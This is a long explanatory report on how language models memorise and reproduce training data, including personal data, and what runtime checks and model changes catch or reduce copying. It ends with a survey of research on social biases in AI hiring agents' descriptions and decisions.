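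Some passages are only partly memorised. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) count the tokens in a continuation that are not the model's first choice. In their example, a model given most of a person's identity number gets one of the remaining groups of digits wrong. The number would count as safe under the standard test, although the correct digits may be the model's second or third choice. Chen and Shokri compared the model's token probabilities with those of a second model, and so recovered some 10-token continuations in which one or two tokens were wrong. They classify about 90% of training sequences as partly memorised. That figure is hard to interpret, because a model's first choice is often correct in ordinary prose it has never seen, and 10 tokens is the length at which the Wikipedia comparison produced so many false positives.

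A model can reproduce what code in its training data does without copying the text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the opening lines of functions from their training data. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results. To count as functionally memorised, the model's version had to match the original on at least 80% of the inputs and share little of its text. A reference model without the same exposure to the code also had to fail to reproduce the function's behaviour. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met these conditions. Text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged.

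OLMo 3 32B reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions near-verbatim after the training stage under study, but its earlier version, used as a reference model, already reproduced 1.2%. Most of the apparent copying therefore had another explanation, such as standard code that any capable model would write or near-identical code from an earlier stage of training.

Models also reproduce examples from tuning, which may include a company's own records if the company tunes the model itself. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated text from OLMo 2 13B with almost no prompt and compared it with the public tuning data using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. One generated arithmetic question had the same sum and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong options. Its text similarity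 was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while its embedding similarity was 0.986.

Barbero and colleagues estimate that text matching undercounts this kind of copying by at least a factor of ten. But they define memorisation broadly, and a high embedding score can also mean that the model has learned a common question format. When they trained another model on the generated text, it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance, so the text was useful even where it was not an exact copy. Their method does not apply directly to closed models, where users have less control over the input format.

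### Personal data

Researchers have extracted phone numbers, email addresses and short biographical details from language models. According to Stout, these details usually have to appear repeatedly online or in standard formats such as staff directories. Academics, journalists and public figures are therefore most at risk, while a model is unlikely to reproduce a detail about a private person that appeared only once. In the recruitment example, the mobile number of an applicant's former manager is more likely to come from memorised training data if many sites had copied the company's directory.

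This pattern is consistent with the effect of repetition on memorisation, but it does not establish the actual rate. Stout acknowledges that developers' standard tests mostly use ordinary text and do not show whether a model will output sensitive details on request. So a low score on the 50-token test is weak evidence of privacy.

The required match length should also be shorter for personal data. Ten tokens of encyclopaedia prose may be easy to guess, but a ten-digit phone number has up to ten billion possibilities. If a model produces a real person's number that appears nowhere in the prompt or the tool results, coincidence is unlikely. The words around the number, such as "Contact me at", are not evidence of memorisation.

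### How often does copying happen in ordinary use?

The available figures for ordinary use are indirect and mostly old. Stout cites a study of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in which researchers confirmed 604 verbatim extractions in more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. They ranked the outputs and checked only a selection, so 0.1% is a minimum. A later study of open models found recoverable training text in 0.03% to 1.4% of outputs. Both studies were designed to find copying, so their prompts don't represent what customers or agents send. If the 0.1% rate also held for recruitment reports, a system that wrote 10,000 a week would produce about ten with copied text.

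Ordinary questions can lead a deployed model to reproduce well-known texts. In a German lawsuit brought by the music rights society GEMA, ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in answer to simple questions, such as what the refrain of a named song was, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*. GEMA had selected the songs, so the case does not show how often this happens.

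Stout concludes from the low rates that memorisation is rare and occurs mainly under contrived prompts, and that rules should govern what models output rather than what their weights contain. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that memorisation happens during training and that the memorised text remains in the model whether or not anyone tries to extract it. In their view, the design of the whole system determines whether the text comes out.

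Much of this disagreement arises because the rates cover different kinds of text. The 1–4% rate is for passages sampled from the training data, many of them obscure, whereas the 95.8% rate is for *Harry Potter*, one of the most widely copied novels in the world, so they can both be correct. The book results do contradict Stout's claim that narrative prose rarely reappears, at least for famous books. They fit Stout's other claim, that repetition is the best predictor of copying, much better. For an agent, the kind of text involved is therefore more informative than the average rate. Finding the magazine paragraph in the recruitment report would be much more surprising if the article had appeared on one website than if hundreds of sites had republished it.

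### Are the weights themselves a copy?

If a model's weights count in law as containing a copy of a book, the vendor may infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the text. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that the song lyrics at issue were "reproducibly fixed in the models", as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The ruling concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the court found it irrelevant that the models store the lyrics as probability values, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court treated both the memorisation and the output as acts of reproduction, and held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover the training of the model, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025). OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the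 same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). In that ruling, which was not yet final, the court compared the model to a compressed JPEG or MP3 file, as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports.

A UK court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2025, and US courts have not yet decided the question. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that, under current law, courts will most likely find a copy in the weights only where the work is easy to extract, though they consider this an unsatisfying policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits that the article discusses. Under such a rule, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B can produce within 100,000 tries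 would matter more than the 68.5% that it has memorised. Under the Munich approach, a vendor that blocks copied text in the output would still have a copy in the weights.

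## Which runtime checks catch memorised text?

An operator can intervene only as text leaves the model or just before. The most direct check compares the output with a collection of texts it should not copy. Training sets can run to terabytes, and the comparison has to keep up with the model's output, so most systems need something faster than a full-text search.

### Matching against an index

A *Bloom filter* is a compact table for testing whether an item belongs to a set. It starts as a long row of bits, all 0. To add a phrase, the software applies several hash functions, each of which converts the phrase into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a phrase, it computes the same positions and checks their bits. If any of those bits is 0, the phrase is not in the set. If all of them are 1, the phrase is probably in the set, but other phrases may have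 set the same bits. A Bloom filter can therefore give false positives but not false negatives.

With b bits per entry and k hash functions, the chance of a false match is about

(1 − e^(−k/b))^k

With 10 bits and 7 functions, the false-match rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))^7, or about 0.8%. A lookup after every token would produce about four false matches in a 500-token answer. Doubling the memory to 20 bits and using 14 functions lowers the rate to about 0.007%, or about one false match in 30 such answers.

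*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree, a method built on this structure. Before the software accepts a token, it looks up the *n-gram* (run of n tokens) that the token would complete. If the filter contains that n-gram, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks another. A false match does little harm, because the answer continues with a different token. If the software instead discarded the whole answer after any match, it would lose about 98% of 500-token answers at a 0.8% false-match rate. A model that is nearly certain of a memorised passage would also produce it again on every retry, so the user may get no answer.

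For the Pile, an 800 GB training set, a filter containing every 10-token sequence took up 40.5 GB. Keeping only sequences that occur more than once reduced it to 1.6 GB. This is sensible because repeated text is the most likely to be reproduced, but the filter no longer guarantees against false negatives for text that occurs only once. The choice of n is also a compromise, because short n-grams block common phrases and long ones let real copies through.

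Ippolito and colleagues concluded that blocking exact copies is "necessary but not sufficient". When MemFree blocked a sequence, models often produced almost the same text with different spacing, a spelling error or "&" in place of "and". One changed token breaks every 10-token sequence that contains it, so the model can copy the next nine tokens before another match is possible. A 50-token passage can get through with five changed tokens and still count as near-verbatim under the tolerance Cooper and colleagues used in their beam-search study.

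To see how much exact matching misses, Ippolito and colleagues also counted continuations that overlapped heavily with the original. This doubled the count of memorised passages in the worst case, but they chose the overlap threshold by inspecting examples and warn that it may misclassify some passages. *SCOPE* (2025), which presents a later method for reducing copying, uses MemFree as a baseline and notes that paraphrases and small edits may get past it.

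MemFree requires control over how the model picks tokens, so only the vendor or someone who runs an open model can use it. A customer of a closed model can instead check finished text against an index, but has to supply that index because most vendors keep their training data secret.

### Filters in commercial products

According to GitHub's documentation, its coding assistant, Copilot, compares each suggestion and its surrounding code (about 150 characters) with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The index covers billions of files, and GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds for each search. If the user chooses the "Block" setting, most Copilot products hide any suggestion that is a match or "a near match", a term GitHub doesn't define. If the user chooses "Allow", they can see which public file the code matches and any licence GitHub has found for it.

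Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This figure is not a rate of memorisation, because it counts any overlap with public code, some of which any competent programmer would write the same way. The check can also miss copied code, because GitHub refreshes its index only every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. A text comparison also won't find a function that the model has reproduced in different words. Meeus and colleagues detected this kind of copying by running the code.

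The "Block" setting does not block matching code from Copilot's autonomous coding agent, which works in the background on tasks that developers assign to it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), a notice from 18 February, explains that matching code still goes through and that the agent's session log highlights it, with a link to the original. The setting protects programmers who accept suggestions one by one, but not those who review only the agent's finished work. A company that relies on the agent needs a separate step that reads the log and holds back the code until someone has checked the licence.

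Microsoft sells a scanner for the output of any language model, called protected material detection. For text, Microsoft lists four categories:

- News, where the limit is 200 characters of copied or substantially similar text.
- Song lyrics, where the limit is 11 words.
- Recipes, where the scanner looks for copied anecdotes and descriptions of 40 characters or more, but not lists of ingredients.
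- "Selected web content", which currently means a single site, webmd.com, again with a limit of 200 characters.

The magazine paragraph in the recruitment report is long enough to trigger the news rule, but the rule will catch it only if Microsoft's collection includes that magazine. None of the four categories covers novels, although one of Microsoft's suggested uses mentions excerpts from books. Novels were the texts that production models reproduced at greatest length in the extraction tests. The code scanner's index ends on 6 April 2023, so it cannot match anything published on GitHub since then.

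Microsoft also offers these checks for agents built on Foundry, its platform for AI applications. Microsoft says the agent version is still in preview and can scan at four points: the user's input, each tool call, each tool response and the final output. An agent's own set of checks completely replaces the underlying model's set. If a team turns on protected-material detection for the model but leaves it out of the agent's set, nothing scans for copied text. According to Microsoft, Foundry's guided setup turns on the detection when the operator says that the agent writes or runs code, so the operator of an agent that writes only prose should check the setting.

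Google's Gemini API can stop an answer partway and return the code RECITATION, which Google defines as a response "flagged for unauthorized citations". The API can also return citation data for recited passages, which Google says come "from copyrighted material in the foundational LLM's training data". Some developers report that RECITATION also blocks text they supplied themselves.

### Copies of text from the prompt

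Several users describe this problem in posts on Google's developer forums, but nobody has independently checked their accounts. Daniel, who posted *finishReason*, runs a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and court reports uploaded by its users. Gemini repeatedly stopped in the middle of these summaries, in one case after 347 tokens of output on a prompt of about 256,000. *Encountering the finishReason* describes extracting text from documents with the owner's permission. Some of the blocked responses came with a link to the same text on the open web. In Halas's post, *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, the task was to translate or modify the developer's own website, and every source that Gemini cited was a page of that site.

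The filter may simply compare the output with text from the web and ignore the prompt. A court report or a standard lease clause can be both in the uploaded file and on a public website, so the output matches even though the model took it from the file. The forum posts fit this explanation but don't prove it. They also can't show how often the problem occurs, because people mostly post when something has gone wrong.

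Agents routinely quote retrieved documents, so such false alarms can disrupt them more than they would an ordinary chatbot. *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* describes a case in which Gemini had a search tool for a store of personal documents. The same prompt failed every time, so an automatic retry would not have helped. In Daniel's case, the blocked response also lacked a field that the receiving software required, and the program crashed instead of reporting a block. An agent's software should therefore treat this stop code as a separate outcome with its own instructions.

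An operator who keeps full records of a run can separate the two kinds of copy:

1. Compare the output with the index and mark every matching passage.
2. Search for each marked passage in the prompt, the retrieved documents and the tool results.
3. If the passage is there, treat it as a quotation, and check whether the agent may quote it and has named the source.
4. If it is not there, treat it as possible memorisation and hold it back.

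In the recruitment example, a job description copied from the company's own files would end at step 3, and the magazine paragraph would reach step 4. The word "possible" is needed because a match alone does not prove memorisation, which is why Cooper and colleagues used control passages. Step 2 should compare the whole passage, since an agent may quote the opening of an article from a search result and continue it from memory.

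### Personal data

A phone number has a recognisable form, so software can find one without an index. The simplest detector is a pattern rule, such as "07 followed by nine digits" for a UK mobile number. Payment card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the others, so a rule can reject nine out of ten random strings of the right length. Rules are fast and easy to audit, but they miss unusual formats, and no rule can list every personal name. Detectors therefore find names with *named-entity models*, classifiers that use context to label words as people, places or organisations. "Paris" should be labelled as a person in "Paris Whitmore has ten years' experience" and as a place in an address.

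Newer products apply detectors of this kind throughout an agent's run. UiPath, which sells automation software, lets operators check for personal data in the agent's input and output, in each exchange with the model, and in tool inputs and outputs. Operators also set a confidence threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more personal data through. The check can also write to a log without interrupting the agent, so operators can count false alarms before they let it block the agent's work. Microsoft's agent checks include a personal-data control in preview, and Gemini has a separate stop code for sensitive personal information.

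Microsoft's overview of the control doesn't report the detector's recall or precision, so an operator has to measure both. One way is to have people mark the personal data in a few hundred real reports and compare their marks with the detector's. The reports should come from the operator's own work, because names, addresses and identity numbers differ between countries, and a detector that performs well on American emails may do worse on Polish CVs.

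Even perfect recall and precision for personal data would not make the tool a good detector of memorised data. The recruitment agent reads 60 CVs, and its report may correctly include each applicant's name, phone number, email address and home address, which makes 240 items. If the report also contains one memorised phone number, a perfect personal-data detector raises 241 alarms, only one of which concerns memorisation. If it blocks everything it finds, the report becomes useless.

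Searching the run's records removes most of these alarms, as it does for copied passages. The software should first convert numbers to a common format, because "+44 7700 900123" in a CV and "07700 900 123" in the report are the same number. Any number that still has no match is either memorised or invented. The detector cannot distinguish the two, because both can have a valid format and many private numbers are not in any directory.

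### What token probabilities add

A model often gives a memorised number a higher probability than one it has made up. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, using two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They tuned the models on emails from the energy company Enron, including 2,000 that contained phone numbers, then gave the models the text before each number and recorded what they wrote. Llama reproduced 33.5% of the numbers that occurred once in the tuning data and 73.6% of those that occurred five times. Qwen reproduced 44.8% and 94.4%.

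The probability of the generated number distinguished correct numbers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.91 for both models. A classifier that used only the words reached 0.64. This is encouraging for companies that tune models on their own correspondence, provided they have access to the token probabilities. But the models were small and had recently been trained on the numbers, and each prompt contained the exact text that preceded the number. An agent that writes a report from CVs works under different conditions.

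Al Sahili and colleagues tested *membership inference* methods, which judge whether a text was in a model's training data. Most of these methods start from the text's probability and try to correct for how predictable the text is in general. For example, one method divides the probability by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text is easy to compress and to predict. If such scores were reliable, an operator could flag memorised text without having the training data.

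Scores for detecting memorised text were not reliable enough on longer passages. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older open model, the first halves of 1,000 passages that each occurred once in its training data. The model generated 20 continuations per passage, and the researchers kept the most probable one. About half of the kept continuations were exact copies. The best score, which compares the probability of a continuation with and without its prompt, caught 41% of the exact copies at a false-positive rate of 5%. Plain probability caught 37%. To catch 95% of the copies with the best score, an operator would have to accept false alarms on 42% of the other continuations. Combining all the scores in a trained classifier raised the AUROC from 0.873 to 0.913, but the training required examples already labelled as copies or non-copies, which an operator rarely has. The benchmark's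 organisers had also picked passages that were fairly easy to extract.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses membership scores as a filter in financial prediction, where a model asked to predict a share price on a past date may recall what happened instead of forecasting it. The researchers collected 299,600 scores from seven models and tested whether the scores could identify which models had a given date in their training data. The raw scores seemed to do so, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.99. But some models produce higher scores than others on every prompt. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences, the AUROCs fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, which is about chance.

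The filter did not improve investment results either, and dropping the weakest model worked better. An earlier version of the paper reported a large gain, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding errors, including trading costs charged to the competing strategies but not to their own. The two studies differ partly because Al Sahili and colleagues looked for exact copies of specific passages, which leave a stronger trace in a model's probabilities than general exposure to a period of financial data. Neither result justifies blocking an agent's output based on a membership score alone.

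Comparing two models gives a more specific signal. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) pairs a large model that may have memorised a text with a smaller, safer one that has not, and measures how far their predictions differ at each step. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the large model's probability for a token, q is the small model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If both models give the next token a probability of 0.99 and agree on the rest, the divergence is zero, so a predictable phrase such as "one, two, three, four" does not raise an alarm. If the large model gives it 0.99 and the small one 0.01, the divergence is about 4.5.

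*Anchored Decoding* tested the measure with Llama 3.1 70B and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on openings from copyrighted books, requests for biographies, and story prompts posted online after Llama's training cutoff. The story prompts were a control because they resemble fiction that Llama could not have memorised. Divergence was a reliable sign of memorisation in this comparison, and the risk of copying was highest near the start of the output. A check that waits for a few hundred words may therefore miss the easiest point to intervene. The signal is ambiguous, though, because a large model can also be more confident than a small one simply because it knows more.

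### Reading activations before the model writes

A check can also run before the model generates its first token, using the activations produced while it processes the prompt. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from these activations whether the model was about to copy. They gave models excerpts from well-known fiction and measured how closely each continuation matched the real text. For each excerpt, they averaged the final layer's activations over the prompt, then trained the probe to separate the closest matches from the most distant ones. A second version of the probe also received related passages from a database of protected works.

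The headline accuracy of 92% to 95% is for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. For models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy was 71% to 85% when the researchers compared the top 30% of matches with the bottom 30%. They left out the middle 40%, where copying is hardest to identify. When they kept only the top and bottom 10%, accuracy was above 91% for every model and reached 100% for the largest. A runtime check would also have to classify the middle cases, so it would probably be less accurate.

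The test data also contained equal numbers of high and low matches. If the probe caught 95% of copies with a false-positive rate of 5%, and one prompt in 100 led to copying, its precision would be about 16%, even without any ambiguous cases. The labels are also relative, so in a model that rarely copies, some continuations in the top 30% may share little with the original.

Zhang and colleagues also tried books published in 2025, after the 70B model's cutoff. The continuations had little in common with the real text, and none was similar enough to label as a copy. Without any copies, the researchers could not train or score the probe on these books, so the experiment does not show how often it would raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar novel. The probe may partly be recognising famous books instead of detecting that a copy is coming.

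The probe was much faster than generating a continuation and comparing it with the original, taking between 0.06 and 0.14 seconds per prompt rather than between 0.35 and 1.68 seconds. Asking the language model itself to judge the risk was slower than the probe and only slightly better than chance. An agent might use the probe to decide which steps need a full comparison with an index. A false alarm would then add a second of computation rather than cause the agent to lose a report. The probe would first need testing on agents' prompts, which can mix instructions, web pages and tool results over many thousands of tokens. Like probes trained to detect false statements, it also requires access to the model's activations.

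### Making memorised text harder to reproduce

A vendor can alter the model to produce fewer copies instead of detecting them. In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) added a layer to a finished model, just before the part that converts its last activations into token probabilities, and trained only that layer. During training, the layer adds noise to the activations, and the loss penalises passing on too much detail. The researchers expected this to reduce copying more than general fluency, because an exact copy should depend more on fine detail.

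They measured copying as the number of overlapping passages that the model had at least a 0.001 chance of continuing exactly. Because any new layer might disturb memorised text, they also trained an ordinary layer in the same position as a control. These are the counts for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Book | Original model | With ordinary layer | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
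| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The bottleneck cut the count by 97% for *The Fellowship of the Ring* but by only 33% for *Crime and Punishment*. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which had memorised less of all four books, the reductions ranged from 59% to 85%. The ordinary layer accounted for a good part of the effect in both models.

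The counts depend heavily on how much of each 100-token passage the model receives. For *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, with an 80-token prompt and a 20-token continuation, the counts were 320 passages for the original Llama model and 163 with the bottleneck. When the prompt and continuation were 50 tokens each, the counts were 15 and 1. So a large count may consist mostly of short continuations, which are weaker evidence of memorisation.

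The effect on ability also differed between the models. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 49.7 to 49.5. Llama's fell from 64.0 to 59.8, but the ordinary layer lowered it almost as much, to 60.0. Llama's score for following instructions rose from 15.5 to 25.2 with either layer, so that gain came from the extra training rather than the bottleneck. Generating each token took 9% to 10% longer.

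The layer raises no alarms, so an operator still needs a separate check to catch the copies that get through. The memorised text also stays in the original weights, and anyone who has those weights can remove the layer.

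## Which biases from web text show up in agents' decisions?

The recruitment agent could show bias in three ways. It could make an offensive statement, such as calling older applicants useless. It could give skewed descriptions of similar people, such as calling a man "decisive" and an equally qualified woman "supportive". Or it could make unequal decisions, such as scoring Okafor's CV lower because of the name. Tuning has made offensive statements much less common, but a model that never insults anyone can still produce skewed descriptions and unequal decisions.

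### Why insults are easier to remove than unequal decisions

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced text that favoured "we" and disparaged other groups, but only some of the tuned models did.

Tuning on individual answers discourages insults much more directly than unequal decisions. People who compare answers during tuning can recognise an insult and mark it down, but a CV score of 5.8 for Okafor looks reasonable to them because they can't see what the same CV would have scored under another name.

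Tuning can reduce bias in the statements a model agrees with while increasing bias in its word associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked whether they agreed with statements that linked "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the tuned model 8.1%. In a word-association test, the models had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The base model linked "black" to the negative word in 64.1% of cases and the tuned model in 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected from random matching.

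In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight tuned models from 2023 and 2024. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". The same model had correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions on a standard bias test.

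Word associations are weak evidence about hiring, however, because a hiring agent reads names rather than colour words. When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model linked the Black names to negative words in only 38.5% of cases, which is less than chance. Its activations suggested that it treated "black" as a colour in the original test, so its training against racism may not have taken effect there. Part of the 91.4% may reflect the colour's gloomy connotations.

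Bai and colleagues also tested decisions by having models write short profiles of two people and then assign the people to two roles. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. These biases were weaker than those in the word associations. The test also forces the model to treat the two people differently, whereas a recruitment agent can give both the same score.

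### Skewed descriptions can come from the input

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of descriptions, reported in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five mostly older models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior HR expert.

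The recommendations for women contained more words about warmth and fewer about initiative than those for men, but the models had mostly repeated this wording from the CVs. The researchers had described women in the CVs as "empathetic" and men as "decisive", for example, because human writers often do the same.

Men's versions also received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. A follow-up with 300 CVs and four models varied the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Words coded as male raised the estimate in all eight combinations, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An agent that reads reference letters could therefore offer someone a lower salary because of the adjectives a human writer chose, even if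 the letters contained no names.

A skewed description can also matter when a person makes the final decision. *MIRAGE* (2026), which sets out tests for anti-Muslim bias, argues that slanted summaries of refugees' claims bias the officials who rely on them. In the recruitment example, the head of operations sees only the agent's report, not the 60 CVs.

### Hiring experiments disagree about who benefits

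Many recent experiments find that models favour groups that human employers have often disadvantaged. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that signalled different races or genders and told the models not to discriminate. In a bare version of the task, Black and White candidates' interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models.

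The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B reached 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

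In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found hiring gaps of about 3 to 5 points in the same direction. They used CVs from Karvonen and Marks, so this is not entirely independent confirmation. But they also found a similar effect in lending, where Claude Sonnet 4 approved applications 3.7 points more often if they mentioned a minority religion.

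In the broadest study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on profiles for 177 occupations, with each candidate's group stated outright. Tuned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, whereas in earlier experiments with human employers, women received only 4% more positive responses. The models chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, while the human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. The models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others, a smaller penalty than the 41% fewer positive responses disabled applicants received from human employers.

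In the newest models tested, the racial gap is close to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, approved or ranked applications in hiring, lending and medical triage, and the main tests varied only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). Being listed first raised an applicant 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as much as any group's names did.

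This null result is consistent with Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias with short, bare prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and only twelve basic profiles in each field. The smaller gaps could be due to newer models, simpler prompts or both. Testing the newer models with realistic company details would help separate these explanations.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,909 decisions by four models. In the four hiring tests where names made a detectable difference, White men's names received the lowest scores, but the effect was small, at 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between repeated calls.

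An earlier draft of the same paper reported substantial bias because of a statistical error. The researchers compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Even if names have no effect, the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so their ratio of 2.4 was close to what chance alone would produce.

In the recruitment example, Whitmore's score is 1.3 points above Okafor's on a ten-point scale. This gap is far larger than the average effect of names in recent models, so names alone are unlikely to explain it.

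### What changes the direction of the bias

The direction of a bias can depend on the task. Keita and colleagues found lower salary estimates for women, while Wang and colleagues found that models selected women more often. The two studies used different models and CVs, but Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study that found both patterns in one experiment, with bias in favour of some groups in hiring and against the same groups in salary offers.

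The wording of the job advert also affects which candidates models recommend. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with different adverts. When the advert used inclusive language, the models recommended White candidates less than Black, Hispanic and Asian ones. Language that hinted at exclusion led to lower scores for all four groups than inclusive language did, with large drops for the non-White candidates. An employer could therefore change how models treat groups relative to each other by editing an advert, without changing the model or the scoring instructions.

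A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to its choices, as tests for age bias show. All ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) rejected the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers. But when Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten tuned open models choose between two applicants, the models tended to favour the younger one. The tests covered jobs in 76 occupations and signalled age through the graduation date. Older applicants' callback rates were between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points lower. The two studies tested different models, but an employer who relied on a questionnaire alone could miss such a penalty.

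### Bias against a way of writing

A CV with the name removed can still contain clues to a person's background, such as dialect. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* that language models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, even when the text didn't mention race. The same models described African Americans relatively positively when race was explicit.

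In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found the effect in the later models Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models rated the African American English versions lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness and higher on aggression. The gap was larger when the model saw both tweets together, as it would when ranking applicants. Unlike Hofmann's team, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse. These models are no longer among the strongest, and the test measured ratings of tweets rather than hiring decisions, so it doesn't show how much dialect affects a current agent's decisions.

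Models can also favour the style of other models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked several models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kind of choice. These are the shares that chose the text by GPT-4:

| Type of text | Human readers | Models |
|---|---|---|
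| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Film plot summaries | 58% | 70% |

If the machine-written texts were better, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. Thirteen people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap for products is very large. The gap for films disappeared when the texts came from the older GPT-3.5.

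The preference extends to job applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models prefer CVs they wrote themselves to ones written by people, even after controlling for quality, and that the preference is stronger in larger models. An applicant who used the same model as the employer could gain an advantage unrelated to their suitability for the job.

### Are these biases inherited from web text?

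Calling a bias "inherited" implies that the model learned it from its training text. The most direct test compares a base model with its tuned version, but many experiments include only tuned models.

| Finding | Likely origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile statements about other groups (Hu and colleagues) | Web text | Nearly all base models made them, but only some tuned models did |
| "Black" linked to negative words (Sun and colleagues) | Web text, then tuning | The base model was already above chance, and tuning strengthened the link |
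| Advantage for women and Black candidates (Wang and colleagues) | Mainly tuning | Effects were small in base models |
| Penalty for older applicants (Bone and colleagues) | Mainly tuning | Eight of ten models shifted against older applicants |
| Lower ratings for African American English (Kondapally and colleagues) | Not established | The experiment compared no base and tuned versions, though both stages could contribute |
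| Lower salary estimates for women (Keita and colleagues) | Not established | The study did not separate pretraining from tuning |
| Gaps that appear with company details (Karvonen and Marks) | Not established | The experiments did not compare base and tuned versions |
| Preference for machine-written text (Laurito and colleagues) | Not established | The experiment tested behaviour, not its cause |

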